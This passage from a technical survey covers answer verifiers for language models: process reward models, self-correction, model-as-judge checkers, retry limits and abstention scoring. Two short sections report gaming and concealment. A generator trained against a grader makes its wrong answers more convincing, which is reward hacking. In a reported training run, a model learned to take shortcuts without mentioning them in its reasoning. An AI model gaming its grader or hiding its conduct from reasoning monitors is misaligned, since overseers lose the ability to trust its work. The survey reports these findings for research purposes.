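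Training also favours anything the grader scores highly, whether or not it is right. The verifier from the first section accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the generator is right 60% of the time, the verifier accepts 62% of its answers, and 87% of those are correct. Suppose training against this verifier raises the generator's accuracy to 70%, but also makes its remaining wrong answers so convincing that the verifier accepts 80% of them. The acceptance rate rises to 87%, while the share of accepted answers that are correct drops to 72%. A developer who watches only the reward will see a gain of 25 points, although the generator's accuracy rose by only 10.

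Step rewards can also encourage reasonable steps that don't advance the solution. In the first phase of Lightman's labelling project, each solution continued from a step that people had approved. Many got stuck in long runs of reasonable statements that made very little progress. A generator rewarded for each acceptable step could increase its total reward by writing more of them.

Training a generator can make a grader lose its value even if the generator hasn't learned to fool it. Before reinforcement learning, Wang's process reward model chose correct answers on MATH more often than majority voting did (37.3% to 35.1%). Afterwards, it did so less often (41.1% to 42.3%). An outcome reward model that had not supplied the rewards also fell behind majority voting. This suggests, as the researchers believe, that the generator had become too strong for both graders. Whatever the cause, a builder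 should measure a grader's error rates again after training the generator.

DeepSeek gave three reasons for not using step rewards in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on the model of that name. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a trained grader encourages reward hacking, in which the generator earns a high score without doing the task properly, and retraining the grader to prevent this takes more resources and complicates training. DeepSeek instead mainly used fixed rules to check the final answer and the format. It still considered process reward models useful for ranking solutions and guiding search.

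Fixed rules that check only the final answer are harder to fool than a trained grader, but they leave the reasoning unchecked. In Uesato's experiments, generators trained only on final answers made wrong steps in at least 12.4% of their solutions with correct answers, compared with 3.8% for the best system trained with human step labels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tries to avoid both problems by replacing the trained grader with a program that tests whether each step has the required type of input and output. The program rejects steps with the wrong type, but it can't detect a wrong value of the right type, such as an incorrect hotel bill of €240.

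Rewards can also change what a model writes about its own behaviour. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had taught the model to leave shortcuts out of its written reasoning, so a process check that reads the reasoning can't detect them.

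This complicates an argument for step supervision that Lightman and colleagues made in 2023. They considered it safer than rewarding outcomes because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. But they never trained their generator against the grader, so their experiments couldn't show whether its written steps would still accurately describe how it reached its answers after such training. Google cites the accident to illustrate why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

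## Using one language model to check another

A builder can ask a language model to judge questions that no program can decide, such as whether the Lisbon itinerary suits a traveller with a bad knee, or whether a summary is fair to the original report. The process reward models in the previous section need special training, but most of the checkers in this one are ordinary models that receive a question, an answer and an instruction to judge the answer. In the simplest arrangement, called self-verification, the model that wrote the answer also judges it. If it then revises the answer, researchers call the process self-correction.

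### Asking a model to reconsider

Huang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models often did worse when asked to reconsider their answers without outside feedback. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) attribute such failures mainly to how models judge their answers, rather than how they repair them. They tested eight open models on 540 problems in mathematics, science and common sense. Each model wrote its solution one step at a time and then judged the answer. If it judged the answer wrong, it named the first faulty step. The scaffold then deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from there.

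Accuracy rose by 20% to 40% when an answer key determined which answers were sent back for revision. When the model made that choice, it changed 10.9% of the right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 6.2% of the wrong ones.

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Their benchmark, CorrectBench, compares 11 correction methods on seven datasets. In one method, Self-Refine, the model criticises its own answer and rewrites it. Averaged over several models, accuracy was higher with Self-Refine than with direct answers on all six datasets where they tried it. The gain was 1 to 8 percentage points on five of them. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 18.6% to 40.7%. However, a version of Reflexion that also uses no outside tools lowered accuracy by 10 to 19 points on five of the same six datasets.

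### Why the studies disagree

Much depends on how often the model is right to begin with. If its starting accuracy is *a*, self-correction changes accuracy by

(1 − *a*) × share of wrong answers fixed − *a* × share of right answers broken.

With Samanta's rates, a model that starts at 20% accuracy gains 2.8 percentage points, one that starts at 60% loses 4.1, and one that starts at 90% loses 9.2. The break-even point is 36%. Real rates will vary with the difficulty of the questions, but a model that is usually right has many more correct answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. CorrectBench's largest gain came on the dataset with by far the lowest starting accuracy.

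That starting accuracy is also suspiciously low, since GPQA questions have four options and guessing would score 25%. Either the models never saw the options, or many of the direct answers were missing or unreadable. If answers were missing or unreadable, a second call that only produced a readable answer would count as a correction.

The prompts also differed in other ways. The published baseline prompt is only an instruction to give the final answer in a set format, while the published Self-Refine prompt includes nine worked examples in Python, so some of the gain may come from the examples or from writing code. The examples can also mislead the model. In one published trace, the question is about the degree of a polynomial, but the model reviews code for a parking-lot problem, apparently taken from its prompt, and submits that problem's answer.

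Some experiments also give the model information it wouldn't have in actual use. In CorrectBench's sample trace for Reflexion, the model submits an answer and receives the message "Answer is CORRECT", which makes self-verification unnecessary. Tie and colleagues also report that chain-of-verification, run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fixed 40.8% of wrong answers and made only 7.5% of right ones wrong. But they took the answers from different models, so Claude was apparently correcting other models' mistakes as well as its own.

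Selecting only wrong answers has a similar effect. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested three older models on grade-school problems that each had got wrong. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its errors when asked whether its solution was correct. When asked to check and correct the solution, it reached the right answer in 29% of cases, so it must often have solved the problem afresh without recognising the mistake. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its errors but corrected only 27%. The experiment doesn't show how many right answers the same prompt would have made wrong, because it included only wrong answers.

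The rule for ending the loop matters as well. Samanta and colleagues sorted their results by how each loop ended.

| How the loop ended | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The model accepted its answer | 2.5% | 6.4% |
| The model rejected its answer but found no faulty step | 51.3% | 2.0% |
| The loop reached the limit on rounds | 77.4% | 5.4% |

When a right answer reaches the limit, every error flagged in it was a false alarm, and each rewrite risked making it wrong. Samanta and colleagues therefore returned the model's first answer whenever the loop ended in either of the last two ways. With this rule, self-correction helped on balance, and it beat Self-Refine and chain-of-verification on seven of the eight models.

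Having the model judge each answer nine times did not solve the problem. When a single rejection was enough to send an answer back, the model made 21.4% of right answers wrong and fixed 8.1% of wrong ones. When all nine verdicts had to be rejections, it made only 6.0% of right answers wrong but also fixed only 3.5% of wrong ones.

### Why accuracy is a poor measure of a checker

Lu and colleagues measure a checker by its verifier gain:

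verifier gain = precision − accuracy of the generator.

The gain measures how much more often the accepted answers are right than the generator's answers overall. A checker can have high accuracy and almost no gain. For example, if 900 of 1,000 answers are right, a checker that accepts all 1,000 is 90% accurate but has zero gain.

| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of verdicts | Precision | Gain |
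|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 900 | 100 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0 |
| Lenient | 882 | 90 | 89.2% | 90.7% | 0.7 points |
| Strict | 765 | 20 | 84.5% | 97.5% | 7.5 points |

The lenient checker is right 89% of the time but catches only 10 of the 100 errors. The strict checker catches most of the errors, but it makes more mistakes overall because it rejects 135 correct answers.

To test the measure, Lu and colleagues paired 12 models as generators with the same 12 as checkers. For each problem, the generator tried up to ten times to produce an answer that the checker accepted. The predicted gains matched the measured ones more closely as the number of attempts grew. A developer can therefore compare checkers after one round of verdicts, without running the repeated attempts.

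The prediction can still be too high if problems differ in difficulty. Suppose the first section's generator, which is right 60% of the time, always solves the easy half of the problems and solves each problem in the hard half 20% of the time. The verifier still accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the system returns nothing after a rejection, 87% of its answers are right, as before. But if it resamples every problem until the verifier accepts, its answers are always right on the easy half and right 53% of the time on the hard half, for an average of 76%. Accuracy falls because resampling produces answers to all the hard problems, most of which go unanswered in a single round.

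### Checkers from the same family

Lu and colleagues used this measure to compare self-verification with checks by other models. Their study covers 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The nine benchmarks range from Sudoku and logic puzzles to mathematics, common sense and specialist knowledge. The main comparison uses 21 models from four families: Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek.

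Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers, slightly larger when it checked other models in its family, and largest when it checked other families. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. The more the text of a generator's solutions resembled the checker's own, the more often the checker accepted wrong ones.

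One possible reason is that newer models have already checked their work before they answer, so a second check by the same model may find little that the first one missed. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of outputs from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The search only shows that the phrases occur, though. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that most such passages barely affect the final answer.

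The advantage of using a different family may also be smaller than these results suggest. When a strong model checks other families, many of the answers come from much weaker models. Weak models make more errors, which leaves more room for improvement, and *Variation in Verification* found that their errors are easier to reject. When the strong model checks its own answers, there are fewer errors to catch. Some of the difference could therefore come from the other generators being weaker rather than from their being in a different family.

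Brand names are also a poor guide to whether two models are independent. The DeepSeek models in the study are versions of Qwen that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its own DeepSeek-R1 model. A builder who pairs one of them with a Qwen generator is therefore using two models that share much of their training.

Gains also depended on the type of task, and were larger in mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than in questions about facts. A model can check a completed Sudoku grid even if it couldn't solve the puzzle, but confirming a fact about chemistry takes much the same knowledge as supplying it.

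### When the checker has special training

A checker from the same family can still work well if it is trained for the task. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) tests a checker on questions that require combining facts from several passages. The generator reasons in small steps, each stating one relation between two things. The checker compares each step with the passages and, if the step lacks support, explains the error and suggests a fix. Kwon and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as the checker on about 11,500 examples of sound and faulty steps.

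The table shows accuracy on 3,000 questions for three of the five generators, and the average for all five.

| Generator | No check | Self-check | Trained checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.7% | 75.1% | 85.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6% | 74.3% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.6% | 77.5% | 86.3% |
| Average of five | 76.7% | 75.2% | 85.6% |

In the third row, the generator and the trained checker both started as Qwen3-8B. The generator lost three points when it checked itself without training and gained almost six when the trained version checked it. Both versions saw the same passages, so the gain didn't come from extra evidence. Self-checking did help Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of the five generators without a check, which fits the earlier calculation about starting accuracy.

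The trained checker may be supplying some of the answers. All five generators finished between 84% and 86%, after starting between 67% and 81%. Suggested fixes also helped much more than explanations of what was wrong. Llama-3.1-8B reached 85.4% with suggestions alone and 77.9% with explanations alone. If the checker's suggestions largely determine the result, a builder should also test the checker as the generator.

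Newer commercial models showed a similar pattern in a test of only 300 questions. Self-checking lowered the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 85.0% to 82.7% and that of GPT-5.4 mini from 86.7% to 84.3%. With the trained checker, their accuracy was 88.0% and 90.0%, respectively.

### Getting a finer score from the same model

A builder can also get more information from an ordinary model's grades without training it. Suppose a model grades two Lisbon plans from 1 to 5. For plan A, it gives the token "5" a probability of 0.9 and "4" a probability of 0.1. For plan B, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Both plans get a 5 if the scaffold takes the most likely token, but if it averages the grades, weighted by their probabilities, plan A gets 4.9 and plan B gets 4.6.

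Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, build a ranking method on this idea. For each attempt at a task, they compute

score = average over criteria and repeats of Σ *p*(*v*) × *v*,

where *v* is a possible grade and *p*(*v*) is the probability that the model gives it. The scale has 20 levels. Three criteria replace a single question about correctness: whether the attempt meets every requirement, whether its output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure.

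They tested each part on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks for agents, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the checker. Pairwise accuracy is how often the checker scores a successful attempt higher than a failed attempt at the same task. Guessing would give 50%.

| Change | Pairwise accuracy before | Pairwise accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 score token to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| From 1 evaluation to 16 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
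| From one criterion to three | 75.2% to 76.4% | 78.3% |

Much of the benefit comes from breaking ties. An ordinary judge gave both attempts the same score in 27% of comparisons, while the averaged scores never tied. In one example, an agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. One attempt compared the old and new results on the real database, and the other never did. In 100 repeats, an ordinary judge with a five-point scale scored the right attempt higher 12 times and tied 88 times. Averaging over the 20-point scale scored the right attempt higher 77 times and the wrong one higher 23 times. Tossing a coin for each of the ordinary judge's ties would have picked the right attempt about 56 times, so the probabilities contained useful information. But the ordinary judge never scored the wrong attempt higher, so a tie may be more useful than a forced choice for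 a scaffold that can abstain.

Repetition has limits as well. It averages out random variation between evaluations, but Kwok and colleagues note that it leaves the checker's bias unchanged.

To choose among many attempts, the method first arranges them in a random ring and compares each with its two neighbours, placing it first in one comparison and second in the other to cancel out any preference for one position. It then compares every attempt with a few leaders from the first round. With 20 attempts and three leaders, the two rounds take 74 comparisons in total, while comparing every pair would take 190.

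The next table compares the chosen attempts with the average single attempt and with the choices of a perfect selector, which would always pick a successful attempt if there was one. SWE-Bench Verified is a set of 500 real software issues that an agent must fix.

| Benchmark | Attempts per task | Single attempt | Chosen attempt | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | Five by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
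| SWE-Bench Verified | One each by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

The paper also gives a much higher figure, 98.9%, for a perfect selector on Terminal-Bench. That selector could choose from the attempts of every system on the public leaderboard, whereas the method had only five attempts by one model. The method achieved 38% of the possible improvement on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the three models used on SWE-Bench, scored 76.8% there in a single run. Running all three models with a checker solved only seven more issues.

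The gains are modest, but the checker was a much older and cheaper model than GPT-5.5, the generator on Terminal-Bench. A checker can improve the choice without being able to do the task itself.

The method ranks attempts, so it never rejects all of them, even when all are wrong. To make that possible, a builder must set a minimum score and measure how many wrong answers exceed it. A rising score during a task is not enough to show that the agent is succeeding, because the checker's score tended to rise in failed runs too. The rank correlation between score and step number was 0.85 in successful runs and 0.77 in failed ones.

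### Training a model to judge its own answers

Chen and colleagues asked whether a model that learns to solve problems also learns to check its solutions. They trained three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems with known answers. They rewarded one version of each model for solving the problems. Another version also solved the problems, but they rewarded it only for judging correctly whether its answer was right. The training data contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so this version couldn't do well by accepting every answer. A third version alternated between the two kinds of training.

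The table shows average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems and, for the first two versions, the average solution length in tokens.

| Model size | Trained to solve | Trained to judge | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% (1,604 tokens) | 21.7% (1,227 tokens) | 22.7% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% (3,273 tokens) | 29.5% (1,936 tokens) | 29.4% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% (4,458 tokens) | 38.4% (1,152 tokens) | 40.3% |

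Models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as models trained to solve, and used far fewer tokens. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models trained to judge check their work when there is reason to doubt it and skip needless rechecking. In a separate test, the 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge was also better at recovering from mistakes that another model had inserted in the first part of a solution.

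The reverse effect was weaker and less consistent. The models judged solutions written by a DeepSeek model. Learning to solve left the smallest model's accuracy as a judge almost unchanged at 46%, while learning to judge raised it to 62%. Learning to solve lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 60% to 55%. But the largest model improved from 64% to 69% by learning to solve and to 70% by learning to judge, so the gap between the two kinds of training may close as models grow. These figures are also accuracies, which are a poor measure of verifier gain.

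Training the smallest model to judge answers made its verdicts more useful in voting. The researchers took a majority vote among the model's answers, then added its own verdicts to the vote. Before the training, adding the verdicts changed little on most benchmarks and lowered accuracy on one from 14.3% to 10.7%. After the training, it improved accuracy on three of four benchmarks and left the fourth unchanged. The largest improvement, 3.4 points, came from solving one more problem out of 30.

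This training needs an answer key to label the model's verdicts, so it can't be used directly for questions that lack one, such as whether an itinerary is too tiring. A builder would have to collect human judgements or hope that the skill carries over from mathematics. Chen and colleagues did not test other subjects or larger models.

### Choosing and testing a checker

If a builder has no trained checker, a model from a different family is the best first choice. The checker and the generator should not descend from the same earlier model, even if their names differ. The checker can be smaller than the generator. If only one model is available, the safest form of self-correction keeps the first answer unless the model clearly accepts the revised one.

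Evidence can matter more than the choice of model. A second model that only rereads the Lisbon plan may miss the Monday closure, but one that also receives the museum's opening hours can check the plan against them. Kwon and colleagues tested a related case by removing one necessary passage from each question. They trained the checker to recognise when evidence was missing and to write a search query for it. Average accuracy rose from 44.9% with the incomplete passages to 85.8% after the search. This is a gain of about 41 points, compared with the nine that their checker added when all the evidence was already there.

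The builder should then measure how often the checker accepts wrong answers from the actual generator. Among 200 answers from a generator that is right 90% of the time, only about 20 are wrong. If the checker accepts two of those, the estimated false acceptance rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. If the checker also accepts 90% of right answers, between one in 700 and one in 27 accepted answers could be wrong. A useful test set therefore needs many more wrong answers than a random sample of this size contains. Planting errors is a quick way to get them, but the generator's real errors make a better test. The builder should repeat the test whenever either model changes.

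## Choosing how many attempts to allow and when to give up

A scaffold that resamples needs a limit on attempts. Without a limit, it keeps drawing answers until the verifier accepts one, and on a hard problem that answer is often wrong. If the limit is a single attempt, the scaffold returns nothing on many problems that the generator could have solved.

### What repeated sampling promises

If each attempt is independently right with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts is right is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N, which keeps rising with *N*. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured this increase in *Large Language Monkeys*. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, fixed 15.9% of the software issues in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt each. With 250 attempts per issue, at least one patch passed the tests for 56% of the issues, while the best system then available fixed 43%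 in a single attempt. Many papers call the share of problems with at least one correct attempt "coverage", which is different from how many possible errors a check examines.

The formula overestimates the chance of success if it uses one average *p* for problems of different difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved competition mathematics problems in 27% of attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that they did so only 61% of the time, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

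The system must also find the right answer among the wrong ones. On the same problems, Brown and colleagues found that raising the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 increased the share with at least one right answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. They then chose one answer per problem by majority vote, with a reward model, or with a combination of the two. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems answered correctly.

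### Why retries add unreliable answers

As the previous section showed, resampling can lower accuracy when problems differ in difficulty. To see how this happens from one attempt to the next, suppose a system has 1,000 problems to solve. Its generator is right 90% of the time on the easy half and 10% of the time on the hard half. Its verifier, the same one as in the first section, accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones.

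After one attempt at each problem, the verifier has accepted 415 answers to easy problems, 405 of them right, and 135 answers to hard problems, only 45 of them right. Overall, 450 of the 550 accepted answers (82%) are right.

Suppose the scaffold retries every problem without an accepted answer. Most of those problems are hard, and an accepted answer to a hard problem is right only a third of the time, however many attempts came before it. If the scaffold continues until every problem has an accepted answer, 97.6% of its answers are right on the easy half and 33.3% on the hard half, or about 65% overall.

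| Attempts allowed | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer | Precision of all accepted answers | Precision of answers added by the last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 100 | 450 | 82% | 82% |
| 2 | 552 | 167 | 281 | 77% | 60% |
| 3 | 587 | 216 | 197 | 73% | 43% |
| 5 | 620 | 276 | 104 | 69% | 34% |
| No limit | 655 | 345 | 0 | 65% | approaches 33% |

The retries produce 205 more right answers and 245 more wrong ones. The verifier's error rates stay the same, but the remaining problems are harder on average because the easy ones leave the pool first.

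### Stroebl's test with hidden checks

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on short Python programming tasks. They used the HumanEval benchmark's original tests as the verifier and the much larger HumanEval+ test set to decide whether a program was correct. One task asks for the positive numbers in a list. A program that also converted every number to an integer passed the original tests, which contained only integers, but failed the larger set, which included decimals.

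The researchers collected at least 200 samples per task from each model. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, ranged from Vicuna-7B and Code Llama to Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. With unlimited attempts, a model's accuracy would equal the share of its passing programs that are correct, averaged over the tasks. This share was lower for weaker models. For some, it was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number of retries could have made them as accurate.

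To find the best number of attempts, Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a right program, nothing for no program and a penalty for a wrong program that passed the checks. They did not penalize computation. When the penalty was four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they compared, and it was often below ten in other cases. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was not to attempt the tasks.

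The researchers attribute the low limits to the split between easy and hard tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks were easy, with an average success rate of 87%, and the other 42% had an average success rate of 13%. The original tests accepted about a quarter of the wrong programs. But with further attempts, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command models than for Llama 3.1 70B. When the penalty was low, the Code Llama and Command models benefited from many more attempts. The researchers could not explain the difference.

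The experiment assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct program, which is less realistic when a model writes the tests. Some tasks also don't make clear how to handle unusual inputs. For example, HumanEval+ marks a program wrong if it reports an error for an empty list where the reference solution returns an empty list, although the task may allow either.

### What later studies add

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that the original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B and 31% of those by GPT-4o. The paper presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' result, but it looks like the opposite because the paper measures the share of wrong programs that pass, while they plotted the share of passing programs that are right. Suppose GPT-4o gets 900 of 1,000 programs right and Vicuna gets 100 right. At those rates, 31 of GPT-4o's 931 accepted programs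 are wrong (3%), compared with about 14 of Vicuna's 114 (12%). GPT-4o's mistakes are harder to detect, but in this example it makes so few that its accepted programs are still more reliable.

The HumanEval analysis reuses samples that Stroebl's team released, so it is not independent evidence about newer models. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested more recent coding agents, including one that used Gemini 3 Pro. They strengthened the tests for SWE-Bench Verified by having language models write plausible but wrong patches and then tests that reject them. The top 30 agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 19.8% of these. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one issue, a password had to be converted to text before another function could use it. The original test tried only passwords that were already text,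 so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

Models wrote the new tests, so some of the rejected patches may have been acceptable, although the researchers tried to remove tests that required one particular solution. The study doesn't measure the effect of retries, but it shows that weak tests remained a problem for systems much stronger than Stroebl's. It also casts doubt on Brown's 56%, which counts every patch that passed the original tests of a related benchmark.

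Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on retries in *Mining or Synthesis?*. They grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution. When fewer attempts were allowed, every solution was rejected. Human experts then examined a sample of the accepted solutions.

| Attempts needed | Accepted solutions that experts judged wrong |
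|---|---|
| 2 | 28% |
| 3–4 | 35% |
| 5–8 | 49% |

The paper describes many such solutions as lucky guesses, with a correct answer but broken reasoning, so the figures probably overstate the share of wrong final answers. Two language models that judged the solutions found far fewer faults, flagging 24% and 13% of the last group. A builder who used either model instead of people would have seriously underestimated the problem.

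### Using extra attempts to be stricter

More attempts can also raise precision if the verifier gives a score and the scaffold raises the threshold for acceptance. For example, a generator might be right 10% of the time on a hard problem, and two verifiers might behave identically at a low threshold.

| Threshold | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
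| Low, either verifier | 90% | 20% | 33% | 3.7 |
| High, verifier A | 30% | 1% | 77% | 26 |
| High, verifier B | 30% | 6% | 36% | 12 |

The average number of attempts is 1 divided by the chance that the verifier accepts an answer. For verifier A, a higher threshold requires seven times as many attempts but more than doubles the precision. For verifier B, it requires three times as many, yet wrong answers make up nearly as large a share of the accepted answers as before.

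Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that results at small budgets generally can't predict which of these will happen. Accuracy at small budgets depends on how the verifier treats low-scoring answers, while accuracy at large budgets depends on whether its highest scores go mainly to right answers. They also prove, under weak assumptions, that resampling until an answer exceeds a threshold is more accurate than drawing a fixed number of answers and returning the best, for the same average number of attempts, though the two methods approach the same accuracy as the number of attempts grows. Because small-budget results can't be relied on, a builder who plans to allow 50 attempts has to test the verifier at the threshold that 50 attempts would permit.

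A strict threshold is useful only with enough attempts. In one experiment in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a language model scored a coding agent's patches. With one attempt per issue, rejecting patches that scored below 0.5 reduced the share of issues fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the scaffold discarded correct patches and had nothing to replace them with. The paper's proposed method used no threshold with one attempt, a low threshold with two, and a higher one with four or more. The experiment counted an unanswered issue the same as a wrong patch, which favours lower thresholds than a builder would want if wrong patches did damage.

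The threshold also has to change with the generator. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. When each generator had its own threshold, set to pass 90% of its right answers, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for only 9 of the 19.

Extra computation can also be used to call the verifier repeatedly, but this raises precision only if it increases the ratio of the acceptance rate for right answers to the rate for wrong ones. On a set of mathematics problems, replacing one call with a majority vote over nine calls to language model judges raised acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. The ratio fell slightly because a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. On graduate-level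 science questions, the same change cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and improved the results.

### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs *c*, and returning nothing is worth 0. If an accepted answer is right with probability *P*, returning it is worth

*P* − *c*(1 − *P*)

on average. This is positive only if

*P* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, answering is better than giving up only when precision exceeds 50%. If the harm is four times the good (*c* = 4), precision must exceed 80%, and if it is 99 times the good (*c* = 99), precision must exceed 99%.

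Returning nothing may also cause a loss, for example if a travel agent then has to plan the Lisbon trip by hand. If that loss is *d*, the threshold drops to (*c* − *d*)/(1 + *c*), which is 70% when *c* = 4 and *d* = 0.5.

A builder should set the limit on attempts by applying the rule to the answers that the next attempt would add, shown in the last column of the first table. With *c* = 1, a second attempt is worthwhile because 60% of the answers it adds are right, but a third is not, because only 43% are. The precision of all accepted answers would be misleading here, since it stays above 50% even with no limit. With *c* = 4, the first attempt barely passes at 82%, and the scaffold should not retry.

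The scaffold can score much higher if it can identify the easy problems. With *c* = 4, one attempt at every problem scores 450 − 4 × 100 = 50. Returning nothing for the hard problems and retrying the easy ones until an answer passes gives 488 right answers and 12 wrong ones, for a score of 440. The best limit is therefore no attempts on the hard half and as many as necessary on the easy half.

Each attempt also uses computation, so the scaffold should stop once it has an answer good enough to return. In simulations on competitive programming problems, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that stopping at the first acceptance saved 5% to 25% of the budget. Using the saved computation on unsolved problems raised the success rate by about half a percentage point. The tests in those simulations rarely accepted wrong programs. With a weaker verifier, the same policy would shift computation to the problems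 where acceptance is least reliable.

Some scaffolds retry a flagged answer once and return the new answer unchecked. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that this, like self-correction, fixes some wrong answers but spoils some right ones. If a retry fixes 20% of wrong answers and spoils 40% of right ones, it helps only if more than two thirds of the flagged answers are actually wrong. In the paper's test on 1,319 questions, replacing every flagged answer gained 8 right answers. Using a further check to choose between the old and new answers gained 15, but even that difference could be due to chance.

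### Estimating precision by difficulty

The scaffold has no direct measure of a problem's difficulty, but each rejected attempt makes it more likely that the problem is hard. In the invented example, half the problems are hard. The verifier rejects 17% of attempts at easy problems and 73% at hard ones, so after one rejection the chance that the problem is hard is 0.73/(0.73 + 0.17), or 81%. After two rejections it is 95%. Stroebl and colleagues use the same calculation in a theoretical model of their results.

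A builder can estimate precision from a trial run:

1. Collect problems with known answers that resemble the ones the system will face.
2. Draw several attempts at each and record the verifier's decision on every one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* typically uses 8 to 64 attempts per problem.
3. Group the accepted answers by something the scaffold can observe without the answer key, such as the type of task or the number of earlier rejections.
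4. Calculate the share of right answers in each group and compare it with *c*/(1 + *c*).
5. Test the resulting limits on problems that played no part in choosing them.

Using one pair of error rates for all problems can give misleading forecasts, because a verifier's accuracy often varies with problem difficulty. On the graduate-level science questions, a forecast made this way predicted that using nine judge calls instead of one would add 10.0 percentage points with 64 attempts per question. The actual gain was 4.8 points, and a forecast that used each trial problem's own rates predicted 4.6.

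Small groups leave a lot of uncertainty about precision. If 85 of 100 accepted answers in a group are right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 91%, so precision may not exceed 80%. Where errors have serious consequences, the builder should require the lower end of the interval to exceed the threshold.

Some problems may be unsolvable by any available model, however many attempts it gets. All 175 systems submitted to SWE-Bench Verified's public results failed on the same 26 of its 500 issues. Passing a failed problem to a different model can also help less than expected, because models tend to fail on the same problems. On competition mathematics, adding Gemma-7B's attempts to those of Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 expected if their failures were independent.

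### Reporting abstentions

Most benchmarks score a wrong answer the same as no answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a system never loses points by guessing. Scored this way, the system in the invented example gets 45% with one attempt and 65% with no limit. With *c* = 4, it gets 50 points with one attempt and about −727 with no limit.

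Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the instructions. An evaluator might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 80% confident, because a mistake loses four points. This is the cost rule in reverse, with a confidence threshold of *t* giving a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*). Evaluators can then vary the threshold and check whether the system's error rate falls as the penalty rises.

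A useful report gives the number of problems attempted, the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and the limit on attempts. Precision alone is not enough, because a system can have high precision if it answers only a few easy questions. It also helps to give separate results for easy and hard problems and for several values of *c*, since the value that applies will differ between readers.

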